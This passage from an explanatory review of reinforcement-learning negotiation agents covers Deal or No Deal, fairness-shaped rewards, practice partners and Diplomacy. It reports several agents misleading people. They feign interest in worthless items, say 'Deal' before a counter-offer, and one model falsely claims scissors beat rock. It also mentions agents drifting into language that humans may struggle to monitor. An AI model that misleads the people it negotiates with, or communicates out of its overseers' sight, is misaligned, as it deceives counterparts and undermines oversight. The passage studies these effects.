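How well rollouts work depends on how accurately the network predicts the partner. Suppose the agent can accept a split worth 6 or repeat a demand worth 10. If the simulated partner gives in four times out of five and otherwise walks away, repeating the demand is worth about 8, so the agent repeats it. If a real person would walk away half the time, repeating the demand is worth only 5, and the agent should have accepted the split.

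### Better deals, but fewer of them

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of the agent on scenarios not used in training. In the tables, conversations without a deal score zero, and the last column covers only agreed deals. The first table shows the results against the imitation model.

| Agent | Own score | Partner's score | Conversations with a deal | Deals that were Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
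| Imitation | 5.4 | 5.5 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.2 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.1 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% | 74.8% |

Here practice and planning improved everything except the partner's score. The results against people were different.

| Agent | Own score | Partner's score | Conversations with a deal | Deals that were Pareto-efficient |
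|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

When the agent with both improvements reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation agent. But it failed to reach a deal so often that its average across all conversations was slightly lower, at 4.6 against 4.7. The two sides' average combined score was also lower, at 8.8 against 10.5. The agent's deals were more often Pareto-efficient, but when failures are counted, only about 47% of its conversations ended in a Pareto-efficient deal, compared with 51% for the imitation agent.

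Lewis and colleagues say that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation in negotiations with people, but its average score was higher only when counting just the conversations that ended in a deal. Only rollouts without reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score across all conversations. Facebook announced that its best agent had matched human negotiators, which is fair in that the agent scored slightly higher than the people it negotiated with, but both sides scored lower than pairs of people had in the original dialogues.

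The agents often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. The imitation model tended to give in, but people often preferred zero points to yielding to a partner who wouldn't compromise. An agent that models its partner as only maximising points will therefore underestimate the risk of ending without a deal.

### Drifting away from English

Lewis and colleagues kept the practice partner fixed because the messages moved away from human language when both copies of the model learned. The reward depended only on the final split, so a message could earn points even if no person could understand it, as long as the other copy responded usefully.

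The fact-checking site Snopes reproduces some lines from these early runs, including one that repeats "to me" many times. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that saying a word five times might be a way to ask for five of an item.

Freezing the partner helped because it had learned only from English. The researchers also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates. This pulled the agent back towards the way people write as reinforcement learning pushed it towards higher scores.

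The agent still changed, as its perplexity shows. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts real human messages, so a lower number means more human-like language. It rose from 5.47 after imitation to 5.86 after reinforcement learning, though some of the increase may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. Lewis and colleagues did not publish a comparison without the supervised updates, so it isn't clear how much each of the two precautions contributed.

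The team stopped some runs and changed the training because it wanted agents that could talk to people. Facebook described the problem and its solution in June 2017. In July, newspapers turned the drift into a story about researchers shutting down a system in alarm because it had invented its own language. Mike Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down."

Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) revisits the episode with Batra. Kahn also finds the shutdown story untrue, but expects that agents that keep learning from one another could develop ways of communicating that people would struggle to monitor.

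### Asking for something worthless

The other well-known behaviour is feigned interest. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which an agent asked for an item worth nothing to it and later gave the item up as if making a concession. They print one example and don't say how many cases they found.

In that example, each of the two hats was worth 5 points to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. For the person, each book was worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2. The agent first offered the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused, falsely claiming that the ball was worth nothing to them. The agent then asked for only the hats, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 points and the person scored 6.

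The books seem to have served as a bargaining chip. But no other split gives the two players a higher total score, a higher product of scores or a higher score for the worse-off player. An agent that asked for only the hats from the start could have ended with the same deal, so the example does not show that the tactic left the person worse off. It also doesn't show that the agent asked for the books intending to give them up. Negotiators often open by asking for nearly everything, and the agent may just have made a large demand followed by a smaller one.

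Better evidence would come from comparing how often each version of the agent asked for worthless items. If the trained agents asked for them much more often than the imitation agent, and scored higher when they did, that would suggest they had learned the tactic because it raised their scores.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents "learnt to deceive", but whether "deceive" is the right word depends partly on how it is defined. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* that some philosophers require an intention to create a false belief, while others think that causing one can be enough. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) avoid the question of intention by defining deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth.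 Under this definition, an AI system can deceive without having beliefs or goals of its own.

A request for the books can create a false belief without stating anything false. Players can learn each other's values only from the conversation, so a player who hears the request will probably assume that the books are worth something to the other side. One such request is misleading, but it counts as deception under Park and colleagues' definition only if it belongs to a regular pattern that produces false beliefs. The phrase "numerous cases" suggests a pattern, but nobody measured what the human partners believed.

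Abdulhai and colleagues propose a measure called belief misalignment, which compares what the listener believes after each message with the truth. In the example, researchers could have asked the person, before and after the first offer, to estimate the books' value to the agent. If the estimate rose from 1 to 2 when the true value was zero, the offer misled the person.

It is harder to show that the agents intended to deceive, so "misleading" is a safer description of their messages than "deceptive". An agent with rollouts chooses a message because its simulated consequences are good, which is at least similar to planning. But the simulation predicts the partner's words, and the experiment did not test whether the network also represented the partner's beliefs.

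The agents misled people in another way too. They sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, such words usually came near the end, and the other player rarely continued to negotiate. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the trained agents therefore treated these words as a way to get an offer accepted. Real people found this frustrating. (The researchers misled the participants as well, by telling them that they were talking to other people.)

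### Separating the move from the wording

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) tried to prevent language drift by separating the agent's strategy from its wording. A parser uses simple rules to turn each message into a coarse dialogue act, such as "propose a price of 150". A manager chooses the next act, and a generator finds a suitable sentence in a collection of human messages and fills in the details. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so the agent can still develop a bad strategy but can't invent a new way of writing.

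He and colleagues compared this design with agents that chose individual words. They also tried different rewards and a hybrid agent, which learned by imitation which type of act to choose and filled in the details with hand-written rules. The table shows the agents' results with people on Deal or No Deal. The last column gives people's average rating, from 1 to 5, of how reasonably human their partner's behaviour was.

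| Agent | Own score | Partner's score | Conversations with a deal | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 5.5 | 5.3 | 78% | 4.6 |
| Imitation, words | 4.7 | 5.0 | 70% | 3.8 |
| Imitation, acts | 5.2 | 5.0 | 67% | 3.2 |
| Own score as reward, words | 2.9 | 1.8 | 33% | 1.7 |
| Own score as reward, acts | 3.3 | 2.3 | 38% | 2.8 |
| Fairness as reward, words | 5.7 | 5.9 | 79% | 3.2 |
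| Fairness as reward, acts | 4.2 | 5.4 | 77% | 3.5 |
| Hybrid with rules | 5.2 | 5.2 | 72% | 4.2 |

Separating strategy from wording made the selfish agent seem more human, but it still reached a deal only 38% of the time. The word-based agent did even worse. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the original system, because He and colleagues left out its supervised updates and rollouts.

The selfish agents had again learned to insist on one offer. He and colleagues attribute this to the practice partner, which often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas real people became annoyed. The same thing happened when they had agents haggle over goods advertised on Craigslist, a classified-ads website. The selfish act-based agent got its full target price whenever it made a deal, but it made one in only 22% of conversations, compared with 91% for pairs of people.

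The hybrid agent avoided this with a rule for making small concessions. It estimated its partner's values and, after a disagreement, gave up the item that was worth the least to the agent relative to what it was worth to the partner. It also asked for an item that seemed worthless to the partner. Hand-written opponent models had long helped agents find this kind of trade.

### Improving the practice partner

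*Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (2021), by Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, addresses a weakness in the practice partner. The paper calls the learning agent Alice and the partner Bob. Bob learned from a fixed set of dialogues, so it has no sensible response when Alice tries something unusual. If Bob gives in, Alice learns that the move works.

Their solution is to have an expert show Bob how to respond. After a round of practice, the program gives each negotiation the score

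s = min over t of log p(x_t)

where p(x_t) is the probability Bob's model gave to Alice's act x_t. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.01, the score is log 0.01, or about −4.6. If all three were 0.2, it is about −1.6. The first negotiation contains the more surprising move, so the program would send that one to the expert first. The expert takes over Bob's side and finishes the negotiation. Bob then trains on the expert's responses as well, and Alice continues to practise against the improved Bob. Her reward is still her own score.

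The expert in this study was another neural network, though Kwon and colleagues hope to use human experts eventually. This network had learned from the full set of human dialogues, while Alice and Bob started with a deliberately repetitive subset. The agents exchanged dialogue acts rather than sentences, so the study tests strategy, not language.

The researchers measured Alice's advantage, which is her score minus her partner's. A positive advantage doesn't guarantee a high score, as MiCROAgent's tenth place showed. In simulations, ordinary reinforcement learning gave the largest advantage but the fewest deals and the lowest share of Pareto-efficient ones. Adding supervised updates had the opposite effect. The new method kept a high advantage and reached more deals than ordinary reinforcement learning, with a larger share of them Pareto-efficient. But the gain in joint value was small. The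 two sides reached the highest possible combined score in 4% of negotiations, compared with 3% for ordinary reinforcement learning, 6% with supervised updates and 7% for pure imitation.

The pattern was similar when 101 people negotiated with the agents. Participants rated the new agent and the one with supervised updates among the fairest and most effective, and wanted these two to represent them. But on average, people outscored every agent, including the expert. Kwon and colleagues infer that people bargain more aggressively than the original dialogues suggest.

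Sending the expert the most surprising negotiations didn't always help. When Alice and Bob started with more varied dialogues, choosing at random worked better. Human experts might give different results, since they wouldn't share the limits of a network trained on the same dialogues. Kwon and colleagues estimate that 50 people could handle 500 negotiations in ten minutes.

### Adding fairness or efficiency to the reward

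Kwon and colleagues also tried giving Alice a bonus for every Pareto-efficient deal. She reached more deals, but a smaller share of them were efficient. The researchers suspect the all-or-nothing bonus gave her too little guidance.

He et al. had more success when they rewarded agents for keeping the two scores close and penalized them for failing to agree. The word-based agent trained this way reached a deal 79% of the time and earned 5.7 points, about twice as much as the agent rewarded for its own score. Most of its offers were reasonable, and people accepted them immediately. The act-based version reached almost as many deals but earned only 4.2 points to its partner's 5.4, so rewarding fairness did not guarantee an equal result.

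## Selfish, prosocial and fairness-based rewards compared

In He and colleagues' experiment, agents rewarded for their own score reached fewer deals, and rewarding fairness reversed the loss. But the selfish agents had also trained with a partner that gave in too easily, so a tougher partner might have helped too. Three experiments on dividing items let us compare changing the reward with changing the partner.

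### Binding proposals and free messages

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues trained pairs of agents without human dialogues. The agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with at most five of each. One unit of an item is worth 0 to 10 points to an agent, and neither agent knows the other's values. They take turns, and either can end the negotiation by accepting the other's latest proposal.

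The agents have two ways to communicate. The proposal channel shows the other agent the proposed division, which becomes binding if that agent accepts it. The free-message channel carries up to six symbols from a vocabulary of eleven. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and sending them carries no penalty and doesn't commit the sender to anything. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, and *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that the sender can therefore lie. When the researchers closed the proposal channel, the agents still made proposals but couldn't see each other's, so an agent had to accept or refuse a division based only on the messages.

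Selfish agents received their own score as the reward. Prosocial agents received the sum of both scores, which weighs the players equally (λ = 0.5). The table gives the joint score as a share of the highest possible joint score. For selfish agents with proposals only, it gives the range of the middle half of the results, which is the same as with both channels.

| Reward | Proposals only | Messages only | Both channels | No communication |
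|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0.81–0.95 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Joint score | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Selfish agents learned to use the proposals. Each lowered its opening demand and ended up with more than half of the value available to it. In one negotiation over five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, agent A first asked for four strawberries, which would have given both agents zero if B had accepted. Two turns later A asked for a possible division, and B replied by asking for four peppers and one cherry. That would give B 35 points and A 37, for a joint total of 72 out of a possible 77.

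With free messages, selfish agents had a joint score no better than with no communication. The agents mostly repeated a single symbol, and one or the other took all the items.

Prosocial agents did learn to use the messages. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the agents' hidden values from the messages. For prosocial pairs, it predicted the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that saw no messages, but its accuracy for the first agent was only 26%. The second agent had learned to report its values, and the first had learned to use those reports to work out the best division.

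The difference comes from the reward. If both agents are rewarded for their combined score, a false message can only lead the listener to a worse division, so the speaker has no reason to send one. A selfish agent would do best to claim that everything is valuable to it, so its partner has no reason to believe the claim and the agent gains nothing by sending it.

However, most of the benefit came from the joint reward itself. Prosocial agents scored 0.95 without communication, since one agent can take everything it values and leave the rest. Messages added only 0.04. When Cao and colleagues trained one prosocial agent with five prosocial partners, each pair used the symbols differently, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.27. A joint reward removes the incentive to mislead a partner with the same reward, but agents that have not trained together may still not understand each other's messages.

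Cao and colleagues suggest that language needs cooperation to emerge. Their experiment supports this only for agents with no memory of earlier negotiations, where a liar can't lose its partner's trust. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated negotiations would give selfish agents a reason to send true messages. Lewis and colleagues' selfish agents did use language to bargain, but they had first learned English by imitating people.

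The deadline also affected how selfish agents negotiated. With a fixed limit of ten turns, selfish agents using proposals took 9.99 turns on average, and their joint score was 0.76. The first agent could wait until its last turn and then make a lopsided offer, which the other had to accept to get anything. The researchers removed this advantage by drawing the limit at random, between four and ten turns, without telling the agents. Selfish agents with both channels then took 3.4 turns and scored 0.87. Changing the rules fixed a problem that more training probably would not have. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point about alternating offers, where training cannot remove the advantage of moving first.

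Prosocial agents also used about nine of their ten turns under the fixed limit, but their joint score was 0.96. They seem to have used the extra proposals to share information about their values.

### A practice partner that never refuses

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied why Lewis and colleagues' agents never learned to compromise. Like He and colleagues, they attributed this to the practice partner. They argued that the partner agrees readily because it imitates human dialogues, most of which end in a deal.

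In one example, the players divide two books, a hat and three balls. The practice partner values the hat at 7 points and the books at zero. The trained agent demands the hat and all the balls, and the partner replies "deal", so the agent scores 8 and the partner scores zero. Two agents trained with such a partner get stuck repeating their demands to each other.

Chawla and colleagues tried both remedies. For the reward, they borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed because pure selfishness could not explain how people bargain:

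U = x − a · max(0, y − x) − b · max(0, x − y)

Here x is the agent's score and y its partner's. The number a sets the penalty for scoring less than the partner, and b the penalty for scoring more. The selfish agents had a = b = 0, so their reward was just their own score. The fair agents had a = b = 0.75, so they lost three-quarters of a point for every point of difference in either direction.

Under the fair reward, party A in the earlier example values P at 0.33, Q at 0.64, R at 0.67 and S at 0.71. A therefore prefers S, the equal deal that no weighted sum of the two utilities could select. The penalty can also make a fair agent prefer no deal to an agreement. If the agent scores 3 and its partner 8, for example, its reward is 3 − 3.75 = −0.75.

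A dislike of inequality can also lower the combined score. A deal worth 7 points to the agent and 10 to its partner gives the agent a reward of 4.75, while an even split of 5 points each gives it a reward of 5. The agent would therefore give up 2 of its own points and 5 of its partner's to make the scores equal.

Like the sum of utilities, this reward depends on the scale of each player's utilities. This isn't a problem in Deal or No Deal, where the items are worth the same total to both players. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) tries to correct such rewards for games where players are in unequal positions, though its games are social dilemmas rather than bargaining games.

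The size of the penalty also matters. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) studies a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. With a weight of 0.8 on fairness, both players ended up with the same reward. With less pressure towards fairness, some low offers persisted and the responder earned less than the proposer.

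### Changing the partner instead

The other remedy leaves the reward alone and changes who the agent practises with. Chawla and colleagues trained six agents in three stages:

1. They trained a model to imitate the human dialogues.
2. They trained one selfish and one fair agent against the imitation model.
3. They trained four more agents, covering every combination of a selfish or fair reward with a selfish or fair partner from the second stage.

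Each agent practised in about 16,000 conversations. If a conversation reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides scored zero, roughly as if a partner had walked away.

Each of the six then negotiated in English with about 100 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The scores in the table count failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Agent's score | Person's score | Joint score | No deal |
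|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% |

A fair reward kept failures at 5 or 6% whatever the partner, and pairing the selfish agent with a selfish partner halved its failures. Combining a fair reward with a selfish partner brought no further benefit.

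The selfish agent with a selfish partner had the highest joint score, and Chawla and colleagues consider it the best of the six. But it led the agent with a fair reward and a fair partner by only 0.18 points, well within the margin of error. The agents' own scores did not differ significantly either, so the paper's title overstates the results. The people on the other side gained most from the tougher practice partner, scoring 6.18 points instead of 4.70.

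Part of this gain came from better deals. Counting only the negotiations that ended in agreement, the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner reached a joint score of 13.39, compared with 12.82 when trained with the imitation model and 12.01 to 12.67 for the fair agents. A partner that won't give up its favourite items may have taught the agent to look for points in other items. In one conversation, the only book was worth 10 to the person, and the other items were worth nothing to them. The agent first asked for the book, then settled for the ball and two of the three hats. It scored 7 and the person scored 10. The deal still wasn't efficient, because the third hat was worth a point to the agent and nothing to the person.

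Practicing with the fair partner did not help the selfish agent, which then had the most failures of all. In tests between agents, selfish agents of this kind exploited fair ones, so the fair partner probably resisted too little for the selfish agent to learn anything.

Participants were more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them more, although the selfish agent with a selfish partner came close. Satisfaction and liking could matter more when people deal with the same agent again.

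### How refusal teaches an agent to compromise

Chawla and colleagues compare their result to Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people who pursue their own profit also benefit others. The comparison holds only if the practice partner would refuse a bad deal. With such a partner, the selfish reward raised the joint score to 12.09, but with a partner that would not refuse, the same reward lowered it to 9.79.

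Simpler games show a similar process. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes selfish players who learn to divide money by trial and error. Strategies that lose deals disappear first, but refusals don't by themselves guarantee an equal division. The players then settle either on fair offers or on low offers that the responder accepts. They reach fair offers more often when they give more weight to past experience and future rewards.

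Training can also push too far towards agreement. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning biased its models towards closing deals, which worked against the selectivity they had learned by imitation. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) relies on the same pressure by giving failed negotiations between language models a reward of zero, far below the average of comparable dialogues. Agreement rose from about 92% to 97% during training. This is an improvement if the aim is a joint answer, but an agent that bargains over price could be accepting deals it should have refused.

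An ideal agent could tell a stubborn partner from a flexible one. Chawla and colleagues tried to train such an agent against a variety of partners, but training became unstable. They suggest that the conversations were too short for the agent to work out what kind of partner it had.

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites the experiments by Lewis and by Chawla and their colleagues, among others, to argue that training signals alone cannot reliably secure fair outcomes. It calls for a separate mechanism that enforces limits while the agent is in use. The selfish agents support this argument because their behaviour depended heavily on the partner, but the fair agents are evidence against it because their results hardly changed across three different partners.

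### Training against a growing population

In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) generated practice partners automatically using policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that trains each new agent against a mixture of earlier ones. In their version of Deal or No Deal, the players exchange up to ten proposals but have no conversation. The agents learn without any human data.

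The training loop works as follows:

1. Each player starts with a single policy, such as one that moves at random.
2. The program plays every policy of one player against every policy of the other and records the average scores in a table.
3. A procedure called a meta-strategy solver uses the table to choose a mixture, which sets how often each policy will appear as a practice opponent.
4. For each player, the program trains a new policy to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from that mixture. These opponents stay fixed during the step.
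5. The new policies join the pool, and the program returns to step 2.

The solver in step 3 decides what the next agent learns to face. If it put all the weight on one stubborn policy, the next agent would learn only how to handle stubborn opponents. Li and colleagues introduced solvers based on the Nash bargaining solution. In the basic version, the solver looks for the mixture x that maximises

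Σ log( u_i(x) − d_i ), summed over the players i,

where u_i is a player's average score under the mixture and d_i is its no-deal outcome. The mixture with the highest sum of logarithms also has the highest product of gains. The logarithm makes the problem easier because the function then has no false peaks, so a program that keeps moving uphill will find the maximum. The guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes about four times as many.

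In a game of chicken between two drivers, a solver of this kind that also requires an equilibrium has each driver swerve half the time while the other continues, so they never crash. This solution depends on a shared signal that tells the drivers whose turn it is to swerve, which real strangers may not have.

Li and colleagues tested the solvers on Colored Trails, a trading game in which two players compete to make a deal with a third. Five of the six solvers whose results were closest to the Pareto frontier used the Nash bargaining solution.

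### Searching during play

The agents for Deal or No Deal also search ahead on every turn, in training and afterwards. The search has three parts:

1. A neural network guesses the opponent's hidden values from the proposals so far.
2. Bayes' rule estimates which policy from the pool the opponent is using.
3. The agent simulates the rest of the negotiation 300 times, trying the promising moves more often, and makes the move it tried most.

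Suppose the pool contains a stubborn and a flexible policy, equally likely at first. If the opponent makes an offer that the stubborn policy would make 60% of the time and the flexible one 20%, the probability that the opponent is stubborn rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. Chawla and colleagues wanted their agent to recognise its opponent's strategy but could not train it to do so. Li and colleagues' agent has this ability built in, although it can recognise only strategies that resemble those in its pool.

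The search also needs a number to maximise in its simulations. Li and colleagues tried four: the agent's own score, its own score with a penalty for inequality, the sum of the scores and the Nash product. Combining these with 16 solvers gave 64 possible designs. They trained over 100 agents, had them play one another, and chose four to negotiate with people. Comp1 and Comp2 were the most competitive, Coop produced the most joint value and Fair had the smallest differences in score. They added a fifth agent trained by self-play alone, without search.

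### How the agents did with people

Each of 129 people played once against each agent, and another 217 people played each other. Everyone earned $0.10 per point. The last column shows the product of the two average scores.

| Agent | Goal in the search | Agent's score | Person's score | Average of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | No search | 6.50 | 5.86 | 6.18 | 38.1 |
| Comp1 | Own score with inequality penalty | 5.49 | 5.14 | 5.30 | 28.1 |
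| Comp2 | Own score | 5.54 | 6.00 | 5.76 | 33.1 |
| Coop | Nash product | 6.17 | 6.71 | 6.44 | 41.4 |
| Fair | Nash product | 5.98 | 7.39 | 6.69 | 44.2 |
| Another person | – | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 48.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that only Fair matched the welfare that people reach among themselves. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 6.34 to 7.01 for Fair and 6.72 to 7.14 for people. But people scored 7.39 against Fair, more than against each other, while Fair scored 5.98. Someone who let Fair bargain for them would have earned almost a point less than people averaged against each other.

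The comparison also leaves out games that reached the 120-second time limit, which were 15.2% of games with agents and 6.3% of games between people. If Fair's games timed out at the average rate for agents, counting those games as zero would lower its average to about 5.7, compared with 6.5 for people. The agents waited about ten seconds before each move to seem human, so stubbornness may not be the main reason their games timed out more often.

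Coop's solver gave every policy the same weight, and Fair's spread the weight as evenly as it could while keeping the mixture an equilibrium. Neither agent had practised against a mixture chosen with the Nash bargaining solution, and the Nash product was used only in the search. The study with people is therefore evidence for the Nash product as a goal, but not for Nash-based mixtures. The evidence for the goal is also indirect, because the agents differed in how they chose their final moves as well.

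The inequality penalty gave a worse result. Comp1 and its human partners finished only 0.35 points apart, but their average score was the lowest in the study. Chawla and colleagues' fair agents had a penalty of the same type and did much better, so the penalty alone can't explain Comp1's poor result. Still, a small gap between the players is a poor guide to how much either of them gets.

The self-play agent earned the most for itself, although its lead over Coop could be due to chance. When two copies of it negotiated with each other, they averaged only 4.85 points each. It did better with people because they were willing to compromise, and 96% of the completed games between people and agents ended in a deal. In Chawla and colleagues' study, about a fifth of the conversations with the standard selfish agent failed. Li and colleagues' participants may have been more patient because they were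 paid for every point and didn't have to read the same demand repeatedly in English. Testing a selfish agent on patient people may lead a designer to overestimate how well it will do with others.

### When a prosocial agent meets a selfish one

Cao and colleagues also trained agents in communities of ten, with either one or five prosocial members. They then tested a selfish agent against only the prosocial members, and it obtained between 76% and 100% of the most it could have gained. Name tags let the selfish agent learn which partners were generous. When agents could exchange only proposals and the community had one prosocial member, this raised the selfish agent's share from 81% to 96%.

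A prosocial agent is trained on the joint reward. If a selfish partner refuses every deal except one that gives it nearly all the items, the prosocial agent should accept, because that deal still has a higher total than no deal.

The Nash product doesn't prevent this, even though it falls to zero if either side gets nothing. If the agent can reach only lopsided deals, it picks the best of them. The table shows how this affects the choice of agent, using Li and colleagues' results for games between their agents. Each score is for the agent in the first column.

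| Agent chosen | Other side uses Coop | Other side uses Comp1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coop | 6.67 | 4.43 |
| Comp1 | 7.19 | 4.97 |

Comp1 is the better choice whatever the other side uses, but two people who both choose it get 4.97 each, instead of the 6.67 they would get if both chose Coop. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Training Coop better wouldn't necessarily solve it, because the same traits that make Coop a good partner also make it worth exploiting.

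Language models show the same pattern. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had two models repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, both players get a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine who values a coin at 10 points and who values it at 1. Each player sends the other one message, then both claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, the coins are split in proportion to their claims. They see each other's hands and claims before the next round.

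Prosocial models, which were rewarded for the joint score, let the player with the winning hand take everything and averaged 49.9 points each per round. Selfish models, which were rewarded for their own score, both claimed all ten coins and averaged 27.5. When a prosocial model played a selfish one, the prosocial model got 17.5 and the selfish one 50.6.

The selfish models told each other the truth about their hands, then each claimed all the coins. Misleading messages appeared when they could change the partner's claim. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they ran with little reasoning. The selfish model sometimes said that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this.

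Models that companies train as assistants may have this weakness from the start. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models may reveal their user's private information unprompted and routinely give up contested positions after little resistance. Being open and agreeable helps when a model is talking to its user, but it can cost the user money when the model is dealing with a seller.

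### Cooperating only with those who cooperate

Piche and colleagues looked for a reward signal between the selfish and the joint one. Their method, Advantage Alignment, adds a term to the advantage, the measure of a move's success that PPO also uses. Ordinary selfish training uses the agent's own advantage A_t in round t. The new method uses

A_t + β · γ · B_t · Σ γ^(t−k) · A_k, summed over the earlier rounds k,

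where B_t is the partner's advantage, γ discounts rounds that lie further apart, and β sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose there has been one earlier round and β and γ are both 1. A generous move now leaves the agent 1 worse off and the partner 3 better off. If the earlier round went well for the agent, with an advantage of 2, the expression is −1 + 3 · 2 = 5, and training makes the move more likely. If it went badly, with an advantage of −2, the expression is −1 + 3 · (−2) = −7, and training makes the move less likely. The agent learns to be generous only after things have gone well for it.

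In the coin game, agents trained this way averaged 41.6 points with each other and 26.2 against selfish models, which got 30.0. Purely prosocial models did better with each other, averaging 49.9, but lost far more to selfish partners. The agents weren't entirely fair, since they scored 44.9 against prosocial models, which got 37.1. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish model against a fixed copy of such an agent, the new model learned to cooperate because no other strategy scored higher.

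The method has practical limits. Training requires information about how well each move turned out for the partner, which competing firms are unlikely to share. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy behaviour. All the successful runs used one family of models, and three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, failed. The method also depends on repeated rounds, because a buyer who negotiates with a seller only once can penalise a greedy claim only by refusing the deal.

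## Negotiation without binding agreements: Diplomacy

In most of the experiments so far, the program carried out whatever deal the agents reached. In the board game Diplomacy, nothing enforces the players' deals. Seven players, each leading a European power on the eve of the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 provinces. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each. Whoever controls 18 centres wins.

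Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. Players need this support because a unit alone usually cannot push another out of a province. Suppose Germany agrees to move to Sweden, and England promises to support an attack on Russia from there. Germany can still attack England in Norway instead, and England will find out only when the orders are revealed.

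If nobody reaches 18 centres, researchers usually score the game by dividing the square of each player's number of centres by the sum of all the squares. Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score 61%, 24% and 15%. The scores always add up to 100%, so the seven players have no joint surplus. Any two can still gain by working together, but their gain comes from the other five. Since social welfare never changes, researchers compare scores or wins instead. The average score is one seventh, or 14.3%.

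### Why playing against copies is not enough

Self-play is safe in two-player zero-sum games because an opponent's odd move cannot hurt an agent that has found an equilibrium. In Diplomacy, which has seven players, such a move can hurt the agent and help another player. The agent also needs allies, and players could use many different conventions for proposing an alliance or responding to an attack. Agents that train only with each other may settle on conventions that no human uses.

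In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that DORA, an earlier agent trained by self-play alone, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, it did badly unless the other players were copies of itself. An expert who reviewed its games noticed that when DORA played Turkey, it repeatedly expected Russia not to attack. It didn't seem to allow for people who take revenge even when that isn't their best move.

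A policy that starts from a model imitating people still moves away from human play as training continues, much as the Deal or No Deal agents drifted away from English.

### Penalising departures from human play

Bakhtin and colleagues kept the pull towards human play throughout training. They worked on the "no-press" version of the game, in which players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves. In their method, player i maximises

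u(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u is the player's expected reward, π_i is its policy and π_−i are the policies of the other players. The anchor policy τ_i is a fixed model trained to imitate human play. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all moves a of π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the player more often chooses moves that people rarely make. The weight λ is unrelated to the λ of the mixed rewards described earlier, because this formula gives no weight to other players' scores.

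If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy chooses each move with a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

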